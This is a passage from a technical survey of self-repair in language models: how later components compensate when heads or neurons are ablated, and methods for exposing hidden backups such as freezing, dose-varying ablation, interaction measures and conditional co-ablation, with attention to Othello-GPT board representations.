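To test whether a component's change protected the output, one can repeat the ablation with that component frozen, because measuring the change alone doesn't establish this. Gupta and colleagues ran this test in six Pythia models on the task with Mary and John. They removed enough name-moving heads to take away roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution in each model, and used 1,000 prompts to select the backup heads that responded most. On 2,000 new prompts, they froze those backup heads. In a further run, they also froze two heads that normally suppress the predicted name.

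The table gives the loss in the score, in logits. A negative loss means that the score rose.

| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Loss, nothing frozen | Loss, backups frozen | Loss, backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
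| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing heads that supply much of the answer doesn't hurt the score at all, because other heads compensate. Freezing these responding heads reveals the loss, so the tests without freezing are false negatives: they wrongly suggest that the removed heads don't matter. The results also show that repair can be complete on a narrow task, even though it is usually partial on ordinary text.

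The result depends heavily on which components are frozen. In the 410M model, freezing only the backups leaves a loss of 0.08, which many researchers would still call a null result. Most of the repair comes from the suppressors, which lower the score by about 1.1 logits in the intact network but by less when the name-moving signal weakens.

The larger models repair less. At 12B, the suppressors lower the score by only 0.2 logits, so reducing their suppression can restore less of it. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in OPT, another family of language models. They suggest that smaller models overshoot the answer in middle layers and then correct it, but their evidence is a correlation over training. Othello-GPT is far smaller than any of these models, so it might repair more, but results from one language task are weak evidence about how a game network behaves.

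Freezing can show that later responses hid a loss, but the size of the loss under freezing doesn't measure how much the intact network depended on the removed heads. At 2.8B, the loss with both groups frozen is twice the direct contribution removed. Some of that loss may come from forcing heads to produce outputs that no longer fit their inputs, or from removing other effects that the removed heads had on later layers. As a control, Gupta and colleagues also froze heads that had barely responded.

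Self-repair also occurs when components are degraded rather than removed completely. In the 410M model, Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten name-moving heads in a deliberately crude 4-bit form. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the score fell by only 0.54.

### Why training would produce repair

Networks compensate when researchers ablate components, which is surprising because ordinary training doesn't ablate any. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness much as dropout does.

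Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many layers do similar work. Each treats the residual stream as a draft of the final prediction and reduces whatever error remains. Repair then follows without any training for it:

1. An early component writes a signal that some task, such as copying a name, needs doing.
2. The first head able to do the task does it, and also signals that it is done.
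3. Later heads with the same ability see that signal and do little.
4. If an ablation removes the first head, the task still looks undone, so a later head does it.

The dormant backup in the toy networks behaves this way. Several observations support the hypothesis. Predictions form gradually across layers, and models stay fairly accurate without their last layer. On ordinary text, GPT-2's "backup" heads sometimes move names even when nothing is ablated, so they don't act only when other heads fail. Some heads also respond to their own output. When Rushing and Nanda added three times the output of one GPT-2 medium head to its own input, the head's direct effect dropped, as if the task were already done.

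The researchers also gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal. But they point out that the swap is equivalent to ablating everything between the two groups, so it is close to a repeat of the original knockout.

There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Networks don't seem to repair previous-token heads or induction heads. Some circuits, such as the S-inhibition heads and those that feed them, depend on steps in a particular order that later layers can't easily repeat. Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative, and it seems most plausible for simple jobs that heads at many depths can do. Working out which discs are flipped may resemble those ordered steps more than it resembles copying a name, so the hypothesis gives little reason to assume that a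 game network would repair its representation of the board.

Later studies make dropout and accidental damage look less essential. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), Garg and Beck trained small attention-only transformers on intact arithmetic sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers at test time. The models often still predicted the right next number. They distinguish this from repair after ablation, because the damage is to the input and the surrounding numbers still reveal the pattern. But the result shows that training on clean data alone can make a model robust to damage. Training can also increase repair. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the repair of one of GPT-2's name movers grew steadily as the model trained further on the indirect-object task, before an abrupt shift.

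Rushing and Nanda worried that some apparent repair might just be an odd reaction to activations that no real input produces. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this in an image model, using controls that change a block's output by as much as an ablation does but are unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content rather than the size of the change, a pattern that a generic reaction to damage wouldn't produce.

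### From output logits to world states

The three founding studies measured effects on output logits, and none tested whether later layers restore a feature such as the state of a board square. McGrath and colleagues list a Hydra effect for features as an open question, and note that layer 20 might have replaced missing features as well as the lost logit. Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation. That focus may also bias where researchers find compensation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* points out that direct readings of logits get worse further from the unembedding, and gives this as the reason every known compensating component is in a late layer.

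A board representation in the middle layers has almost no direct effect on any logit. If ablating it doesn't change the output, the self-repair formula gives 0 − 0 = 0, whether the network did not use the representation or fully compensated for its loss.

Some recent studies do follow features inside the network. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) is the closest to the board case. It studies diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a noisy draft over many steps, and uses probes to read a model's internal estimate of how far along it is. Editing this estimate in early layers had little effect. After an edit at layer 6, the probe readings drifted back, and by the final blocks they nearly matched those from the unedited run. Edits to extreme values persisted better. The drift back could explain why early edits had little effect, but it doesn't by itself establish that preventing it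 would have changed the text.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a similar recovery after adding a vector to a language model's residual stream. In later layers, the stream's cosine similarity to the intact run rose back towards 1, and its component along the added vector shrank. The rise in similarity is weak evidence of repair because it can happen without any. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the added vector has length 5, at right angles to it. The similarity is 0.89. If later layers lengthen the stream to 40 in its original direction and leave the added vector unchanged, the similarity rises to 0.99. The shrinking component is better evidence, provided it shrinks in absolute terms and not just relative to a growing stream.

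*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) controls for size differently, by rotating an early activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length. It then finds the smallest angle that produces a clear response near the end of the network. Comparing these angles across directions tests whether the network corrects some kinds of error more strongly than others.

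None of these studies measured a board state, but the self-repair formula adapts to one easily. Replace the logit with the coordinate w·x along a probe's direction, and let layer k be the ablated layer and layer j a later one:

feature repair = Δ(w·xⱼ) − Δ(w·xₖ)

Each Δ is the value after the ablation minus the value in the intact run. Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, the result is exactly the total change in what the layers between k and j write along w. Using this measure assumes that w represents the square at both depths, as it roughly does in Othello-GPT.

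Suppose again that the coordinate for "mine" is 5 after layer 5 in the intact network, and that layer 6 adds 1. An ablation sets the coordinate to 0 after layer 5.

| What layer 6 does after the ablation | Coordinate after layer 6 | Feature repair |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1, as before | 1 | (1 − 6) − (0 − 5) = 0 |
| Adds 4 | 4 | (4 − 6) − (0 − 5) = 3 |

A probe that uses only the sign would read "mine" in both cases, but layer 6 responded to the loss only in the second. Repeating the calculation for each head and MLP can identify which components to freeze when the ablation is run again. If the predicted moves change only when those components are frozen, their response was hiding the network's use of the board.

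The best components to freeze are those that write little along w in the intact run and much more after the ablation. Freezing a component that normally carries the state would restore the state, as freezing *s* did in the toy network, and produce another null result.

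## Whether compensation is a reaction or was there all along

A later component that compensates for an ablation may have been inactive until the ablation, or it may have been cancelling part of the removed signal all along. The output barely changes in either case, but the two cases lead to different conclusions about the ablated component.

In the toy network with a dormant backup, removing *a* gives a null result even though the intact network relies on *a* completely. The opposing unit *n* cancelled 3 of the 4 that *a* added. If it had cancelled all 4, removing *a* would also have given a null result, but *a* would have made no net difference to the intact output.

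Finding a dormant backup suggests that the network has a second source for the lost information, since the backup must get it from somewhere. An opposing unit can compensate without a second source because it only stops subtracting.

### Copy suppression

One attention head in GPT-2 small is a well-studied case of opposition that exists before any ablation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined head 7 in layer 10, one of the negative name movers in the task with Mary and John. On ordinary text, the head does much the same thing in three steps:

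1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights fit this description. For 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the network predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. For 84.7%, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head except this mechanism, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the network's predictions.

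If an ablation removes the components that predict "love", the head has nothing left to suppress, so the logit of "love" falls less than expected. On the name task, McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and attributed 39% of the compensation by later components to this head and a second one like it.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar share in the larger GPT-2 XL. Its copy-suppression heads lower the score by 0.41 logits in the intact run. Removing ten name-moving heads reduced this effect by 0.32, a third of the total repair of 0.97. All other heads and MLPs together contributed a net 0.51. Some of that may also come from units that stopped lowering the score, so the true share could be more than a third.

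The share of the loss that released suppression makes up for varies a lot with model size. When Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from Pythia models, released suppression made up for about 73% of it in the 410M model but just over 10% in the 12B model.

### Varying the signal instead of deleting it

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that most self-repair is opposition of this kind. The researchers varied the signal's strength, because a deletion tests only one altered value and so can't distinguish a unit that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to the signal.

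The researchers used four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each model judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact they asserted. The researchers kept the pairs that each model judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 per model. The score is the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one.

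In each model, one or two MLP neurons account for much of the verdict. Replacing these core neurons' activations with their activations on the partner statement cut the score by 53 to 57%.

Let a core neuron have activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2, and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Forcing the neuron to any value v then amounts to a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

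A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its intact value, and −1 gives it the partner's value. At 0 the neuron is at the midpoint between these values, so it carries no information about which of the two statements the model was given. Doses below −1 push it past the partner's value.

To measure what a later unit contributes at a given dose, the researchers nested a second intervention inside the first:

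1. Run the statement with the core at dose λ and record the score.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at the same dose, and record the later unit's activation.
3. Run the original statement again at dose λ, but force the later unit to the activation from step 2.
4. Subtract the new score from the score in step 1.

The result, E, is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. The paper's main claim is that E follows a straight line:

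E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, "own", is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, so it reflects information from other routes. The slope γ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through this unit. The researchers call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma, which promotes the word "wrong", shows how a counterweight behaves. Its contributions to true and false statements total −2.1 logits in the intact model, about −0.4 at dose 0 (estimated from the fitted lines), and +1.1 at dose −1 (measured). The sign changes because the core signals the wrong verdict at dose −1, so a neuron that opposes the core now favors the right verdict. This doesn't mean that the neuron has become a backup. At dose 0, where the core's signal is removed, most of the neuron's opposition disappears, but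 it doesn't begin to favor the right verdict.

### How well the line fits

The researchers tested 81 units downstream of the core neurons, each either an individual neuron or a single direction in the output of a head or MLP. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 units, 52 of which were counterweights. Of the 13 units without a reliably nonzero slope, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the significance threshold.

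They fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the results at +½ and −½. The lines explained 91% of the variance at these new doses in Llama, 90% in Qwen, 80% in Gemma and 65% in Mistral. This accuracy required separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a single intercept, the predictions for Mistral were worse than predicting each unit's average.

The same test on GPT-2 small used the name task and the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. The core was a pair of name movers in layer 9, and the signal was which of two names they copied. Of the ten heads in later layers that could respond, seven fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

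Two of the remaining three heads hardly responded. The third was the other copy-suppression head, whose response first fell and then rose as the dose changed. When the researchers controlled the first copy-suppression head together with the core, the second head's response became nearly linear. The second head had apparently been responding to the core largely through the first. McDougall and colleagues had earlier found that when the first head stops suppressing a word, the second suppresses it more.

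### The dose in an ordinary ablation

An ordinary ablation also gives a dose, although the tester doesn't choose it. Suppose a core neuron averages 2 over the whole dataset. In pair A its activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. In pair B the activations are 2.6 and 2.2. For the true statement in pair A, m is 2 and Δ is −2, so zero ablation gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2. The other doses follow in the same way:

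| Replacement value | Dose in pair A | Dose in pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation: 0 | −2 | −12 |
| Mean ablation: 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Resample ablation, another input's value: 3 | +1 | +3 |
| Resample ablation, another input's value: 1 | −1 | −7 |
| The pair's own midpoint | 0 | 0 |

Only the midpoint gives both pairs the same dose. Zero ablation inserts the signal for "false" at twice its usual strength in pair A and twelve times its usual strength in pair B. Pair B gets extreme doses because its two activations are so close together that even a small shift is large compared with the gap between them.

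Suppose a counterweight contributes −0.2 − 0.7λ logits to the right verdict. Although this rule never changes, the apparent repair depends on the ablation. In pair A, the counterweight contributes −0.9 before the ablation. Mean ablation raises this to −0.2, which looks like 0.7 logits of repair. Resampling a 3 leaves it at −0.9, which looks like no repair, and resampling a 1 raises it to 0.5, which looks like 1.4 logits of repair.

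Doses also vary widely in practice. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, mean ablation was close to neutral on average but reached doses as large as 5.1 for some pairs. Resampling from similar statements gives a mixture of doses near +1, which change little, and doses near −1, which insert the opposite signal. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation had a median dose of about 0 for both name mover heads, but the dose fell outside −1 to +1 for 40% of pairs with one head and 8% with the other.

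This may explain some of the scatter that led Rushing and Nanda to doubt that self-repair has a single explanation. Even a fixed coupling between two components would seem to produce erratic repair if each token received a different dose. But Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text, where most tokens have no natural partner to define a dose, and the newer paper didn't repeat their experiment.

### The replacement value and measured importance

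The replacement value also affects how important a component appears to be. The least damaging constant that Li and Janson searched for is the basis of a method they call optimal ablation, which sets the component to

a\* = argminₐ E[L(Mₐ(X), M(X))]

M(X) is the intact network's prediction for input X, Mₐ(X) is its prediction with the component set to a, and L measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than a\*. A random replacement's expected damage is an average over the constants it might insert, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. There is no formula for a\*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

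The ablation method affects which components look important, as well as how much damage each ablation does. Li and Janson compared several methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with the one it takes on the same sentence with different names. This removes the relevant information while leaving most of the input unchanged. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. A researcher who used zero ablation to choose components for further study would therefore get a noticeably different list from one who used counterfactual ablation.

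Optimal ablation is still affected by compensation, because the performance it measures includes any repair by later components. A null result is therefore still evidence only about whether the component is necessary. Optimal ablation also inserts the same constant for every input, so the size of the change still varies from pair to pair.

### A straight line can also come from a dormant backup

A straight response between −1 and +1 rules out a unit that switches on abruptly partway through that range. It doesn't rule out a backup that starts responding as soon as the core falls below its intact level. The toy networks show this. Suppose *a* would be 0 if the fact were false, so that a = 1 is a dose of +1 and a = 0 is a dose of −1:

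| | a = 1.5 (dose +2) | a = 1 (dose +1, intact) | a = 0.5 (dose 0) | a = 0 (dose −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of opposing unit, n = −3a | −4.5 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Output with opposing unit | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Contribution of dormant backup, 4b | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Output with dormant backup | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Between −1 and +1, both contributions follow straight lines with negative slopes, so both units would count as counterweights. They differ at the intact dose, where *n* already subtracts 3 and *b* contributes nothing. Above that dose, *n* subtracts even more and *b* still contributes nothing. The researchers tested doses as low as −7 but none above +1, so the best available evidence is what each unit contributed in the intact run.

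On that evidence, the strongest counterweights in all four models opposed the right verdict before any intervention. Some weaker ones did not, so a negative slope alone doesn't establish that a unit opposed the right verdict beforehand. By its fitted line, one neuron in layer 24 of Mistral contributes 0.002 logits in the intact model and 0.095 at dose 0, as a dormant backup would. A direction in one of Mistral's attention heads goes from 0.22 to 0.30, so it supported the right verdict from the start and supported it more when the core's signal disappeared.

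Examining the weights doesn't settle the question either. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the coupling is a property of the trained network, not a product of the experiment, but a dormant backup's connections also exist before ablation.

Apart from the name task in GPT-2, all the evidence comes from one true-or-false task at a single answer token. The researchers chose units whose output weights promote or suppress readable words such as "true" and "wrong". The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays reflects that choice, and the search would have missed any backup without such weights.

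The line is also only an approximation. A quadratic curve predicted responses to the new doses better, with about a sixth of the squared error, though the curvature was small. Below −1 most responses level off, so the line holds only for doses between −1 and +1, and many ordinary ablations fall outside that range.

The paper estimates that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the compensation, but it tested only one strongly responding unit in each of three models, using swaps that replaced the core's signal with a new one. Deletions usually shorten the residual stream, while swaps needn't. The researchers say that their estimate doesn't apply to deletions, so it doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30%.

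### Evidence for dormant backups

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which account for five of the seven heads that fitted the line, are the best reason to keep the older explanation. McDougall and colleagues found that these heads had no large negative effect in the intact run and began to support the right name only once the name movers were ablated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* instead describes their response as the release of a coupling that was already active.

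They also found that the backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, which likely explains the compensation. When the name movers are absent, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. In a sense this compensation was there all along, because the name movers were inhibiting the backup heads. But in the intact run, the backup heads weren't subtracting anything from the output, and they contributed relatively little to it.

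Copy-suppression heads and backup heads also respond to different signals. A copy-suppression head depends partly on the direction that represents the predicted name in the output. When McDougall and colleagues removed this direction from the backup heads' input, most of those heads behaved much as before.

Gupta and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-410M. When they removed the name-moving heads, the backup heads contributed more. When they blocked the name movers' output from reaching the backup heads but let every other component receive it, the backup heads hardly responded, so they seem to react to changes elsewhere in the network. A fixed coupling could still explain this if it runs through other components, but it wouldn't show up in the weights that directly connect the two groups of heads.

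*Every Ablation Is a Dose* concedes that it can't rule out a unit that contributes almost nothing in the intact run and becomes active only after an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* searches for such components. Opposition that existed before the ablation is clearly a common source of apparent self-repair, and in some small models it is the main one, but the evidence doesn't show that it explains all self-repair.

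### Testing several doses

Someone with a null result for a board square can test several doses of a change to the square's state instead of deleting it once. The natural contrast is between "mine" and "yours". Two legal games that differ in just one disc may not exist, so the endpoints can be the average coordinates of the two states along the probe's direction. The comparison has to exclude "empty" because, with three states, no single scale of doses suits every later component.

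1. Set the coordinate to doses of +1.5, +1, +½, 0, −½ and −1, and record the predicted moves at each.
2. Measure what each responding head or MLP contributes in the intact run, as well as how much its contribution changes.
3. Repeat the test with random directions, changing the activations by the same amounts.

The dose above +1 is especially useful. In the toy network with a dormant backup, the output stays at 4 for every dose from +1 to −1 but rises to 6 at +2, because the backup can replace a missing signal but can't cancel an excessive one. A dose only slightly above +1 is best, since activations far outside their usual range can disrupt a network for unrelated reasons. If the output is the same at every dose, the network may not use the representation. It is also possible that an opposing unit cancels it completely, or that another copy is enough to saturate the output. Doses below 0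 represent the opposite state, so any effect there comes from editing the representation rather than removing it.

A report of the result should give the replacement value, the median dose, and the share of positions where the dose fell outside −1 to +1. Without these figures, "mean ablation had no effect" could describe a test that removed the signal in every game, or one that left it almost intact in half the games and reversed it in the rest.

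## Removing several components or copies together

Freezing doesn't expose a second copy that was active all along, so to detect one we have to remove both copies together and compare the effect with that of removing each one alone.

### Measuring an interaction

Let Δ(M) be the drop in the output after removing every component in a set M. The interaction between two components A and B is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't account for:

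I(A, B) = Δ(A, B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Components that contribute independently have an interaction of zero. In the toy network with two standing copies, where only removing both has any effect, the interaction is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4. If the output depended on having both units, as in y = 4ab, removing a, b or both would lower it by 4, and the interaction would be 4 − 4 − 4 = −4.

A hidden substitute therefore produces a positive interaction, but so can other arrangements. In the toy network with an opposing unit, removing a lowers the output by 1, removing n alone raises it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 1. The interaction is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, even though n could never replace a. Removing each component alone usually distinguishes the two cases, because removing only an opposing unit improves the output.

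*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* tested eight groups of three features in Geneformer, the model of gene activity in cells, and measured 5,000 effects on later features. Removing the three features together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects in 94.1% of these measurements, and a larger effect in only seven. If overlap between related features caused the shortfall, we would expect the ratio of joint to summed effect to be closer to 1 in a group that mixed features from two biological pathways. The one mixed group had a ratio of 0.56, slightly below the average of 0.59 for groups from a single pathway. One group is little evidence, but the effects may simply level off as more features are removed.

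The definition extends to larger sets by subtracting everything that the smaller subsets already explain:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) Δ(A), summed over all subsets A of T

Here |T| is the number of components in T, and removing nothing has no effect. Mathematicians call this a Möbius transform. It splits any joint effect exactly, since Δ(M) is the sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of M. For three components,

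I(A, B, C) = Δ(A, B, C) − Δ(A, B) − Δ(A, C) − Δ(B, C) + Δ(A) + Δ(B) + Δ(C)

Suppose a network has three copies of the same information, so that y = 4·min(1, a + b + c). Removing any one or two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Only the three-way interaction, which is 4, shows that the network uses the information.

Testing every set of components soon becomes impossible as their number grows, because n components form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads already form 487,344 triples, and each set needs its own run over all the test inputs.

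Removing everything at once doesn't solve the problem either, because a joint ablation that covers too much can hide part of the loss it should expose. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, replacing its heads' outputs with those from sentences with three unrelated names. Replacing the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the score by 4.75 logits, but replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while those 26 are working but push towards the wrong name once the 26 are replaced, so replacing the 118 as well raises the score by 1.08.

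### Why scores from the intact network miss backups

A cheaper approach is to look for important components without removing any. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation n with another value n′ from the gradient of the output measure L:

estimated effect = (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. This matters for large models because testing each neuron activation directly would take a separate run, and a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion of them in the language model Chinchilla 70B (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

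They also found two ways in which the estimate misses components that matter. The first occurs when an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one token. Small changes to the head's inputs then barely change its attention, so the gradient is close to zero, even if fully replacing the inputs would shift the attention to other tokens. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after it.

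The second occurs when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose these are +1.00 and −0.95, so the true total is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the effect through later layers by 5%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.9975 = 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. AtP\* addresses this with a step called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocks the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer's gradient is equivalent to holding the layer at its intact output, so GradDrop approximates freezing with little compute.

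Kramár and colleagues also replace random subsets of the components that received low estimates, to put a statistical limit on what they have missed. This can catch some joint effects. If each component has a 50% chance of being in a subset, the subset will include every copy 25% of the time when there are two copies, but only about 3% of the time when there are five.

Better gradients can't find a completely dormant backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with a small example, in which the logits are

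z = z_rest + [q + (1 − q)b]·w

The switch q is 1 while a known set of components is present and 0 once we remove it. The backup unit has activation b and can contribute w. A second unit, n, is irrelevant because it is not in the formula. Both units have activation 1 in the intact network.

When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b therefore changes nothing, and the derivative of z with respect to b, (1 − q)w, is zero. The same is true of n, so any score that uses only a unit's activation, its derivative and its single-ablation effect is the same for b and n. After we remove the known set, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. Removing b then deletes w from the logits, while removing n still has no effect.

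The proof covers only scores computed from each unit separately. A score that compares units, or one based on what a head attends to, could still reveal the backup in the intact network.

### Removing a known set first

Conditional co-ablation starts from a component or set S that the tester already suspects, and asks which other components matter more once S is gone. For each candidate u, it takes the following steps:

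1. Remove u from the intact network and record the change in the logits.
2. Remove S alone and record the logits.
3. Remove u as well as S, and record the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

The size of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its probability in the intact network. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change, and changes to the logits of very unlikely words add little. The size can be calculated without the right answer.

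Before it is reduced to a single size, the difference between the two changes equals the sum of all interactions that involve u and at least one member of S:

Δ(u given S) − Δ(u) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), summed over all non-empty subsets R of S

In the network with three copies, let S be {a, b} and let u be c. The two pairwise interactions are 0 and the three-way interaction is 4, so the method finds c without testing each pair. But if S is only {a}, b and c both score zero, because either can still replace the other. Finding several remaining copies requires removing groups of candidates, such as all earlier token positions at once.

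The main test used GPT-2 small's name task to check whether the method ranked the eight known backup heads highly, with the three name movers as S and the other 141 heads as candidates. Removing the name movers alone lowered the score only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals, which is the positive interaction expected of backups.

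The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking method | Network state used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removing the name movers | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Sum of pairwise interactions | Both | 0.927 |
| Change in GradDrop estimate | Both | 0.938 |
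| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since even the gradient estimate does nearly as well when it uses both. Interactions beyond pairs add little here, although measuring only the pairs takes 567 runs instead of 283.

To see whether any equally damaging removal would expose the same backups, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the score and size of the change in the output. These sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. A joint ablation of a board representation needs a similar control.

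The method is less precise than its high AUC suggests, because only four of the eight known backups were among its eight highest-ranked heads. Two measures from the intact network did about as well. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the correct name gave 0.96. The second measure requires knowing what the backups do, but researchers could use the first to choose candidates for a joint ablation in a less familiar network.

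The researchers then removed the name movers and froze the eight highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the score by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads. The selected heads' responses clearly matter, but a large loss under freezing doesn't show that the frozen heads are backups. Freezing GradDrop's eight highest-ranked heads lowered the score by 1.36 logits, and none of them was a known backup.

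The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In twelve further tests, covering four kinds of attention head, the researchers compared each candidate's score with the loss from freezing it on new prompts. The rank correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.123, too low to identify a compensating head with much confidence. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next most likely heads of the same type in only five.

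If ablating the probe direction for a board square gives a null result, S could be that direction. The candidates would be the later heads and MLPs, and the encodings of the same square at earlier moves.

### Combining corruption with restoration

Ablation corrupts part of a normal run. Restoration, the insertion test that Mueller suggested, copies one activation from a run on an input for which the fact is true into a run on an input for which it is false. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines ablation and restoration to find redundant connections without testing every pair.

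They classify the ways in which several inputs can feed one component as AND, OR and ADDER gates. Suppose that a and b are both 1 when the fact is true and both 0 when it is false:

| Gate | Loss from corrupting a | Gain from restoring a |
|---|---|---|
| AND: y = min(a, b) | 1 | 0 |
| OR: y = max(a, b) | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER: y = a + b | 1 | 1 |

Because corruption misses OR gates and restoration misses AND gates, Chen and colleagues search the network once with each method. They label a connection OR if only restoration finds it, AND if only corruption finds it, and ADDER if both do.

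They checked these labels in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect, removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. On the name task, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as we would expect if those heads were interchangeable.

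The labels depend on the threshold each search uses to separate important connections from unimportant ones. If the restoration search keeps too few connections, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the same number of connections in both searches, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee that the two thresholds match.

Restoration can also miss a dormant backup. Suppose that h records the relevant history, b = max(0, h − a) and y = 4(a + b). When the fact is true, h and a are 1 and b is 0. When it is false, all three are 0. Because b is 0 in both cases, neither restoring it to its value from the true case nor corrupting it changes y. Restoring a raises y to 4, while corrupting a has no effect, so the method correctly identifies a as redundant but does not identify b as its backup.

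Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure how far the two tests disagree about a single component. They prove that the loss from corrupting it equals the gain from restoring it plus its interaction with every route that carries information around it. For one of the two standing copies, the loss is 0 and the gain is 4, so this interaction is 0 − 4 = −4. The pairwise interaction I(a, b) = 4 has the opposite sign, which can easily confuse readers who compare papers.

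Restoration and corruption can give very different results for the same head. In GPT-2 small, restoring the most important name mover raises the score by 2.58 logits, but corrupting it lowers the score by only 0.29. It ranks first among all heads by restoration and twelfth by corruption. Over all heads in GPT-2 medium, the rank correlation between the two tests on this task was only 0.15. On a verb-agreement task where the two inputs differed by one word, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996.

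Disagreement between the restoration and corruption tests suggests that a component has a substitute, but doesn't identify the substitute. In GPT-2 small, the four backup heads that behave like name movers all look more important under restoration than under corruption. Yet for three of them, the interaction with the name movers was no larger than 0.02 in either direction. Another backup head showed little disagreement between the two tests, but its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were removed. Only ablating a head together with the name movers shows whether it substitutes for them or overlaps with something else.

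### Searching for the worst combination

If there are too many combinations to try, researchers can search for the most damaging one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* while splitting a model's weights into simple pieces. They divided a 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 pieces and trained a second network to predict which pieces each input requires. On average, the model needed 205 pieces at each token position.

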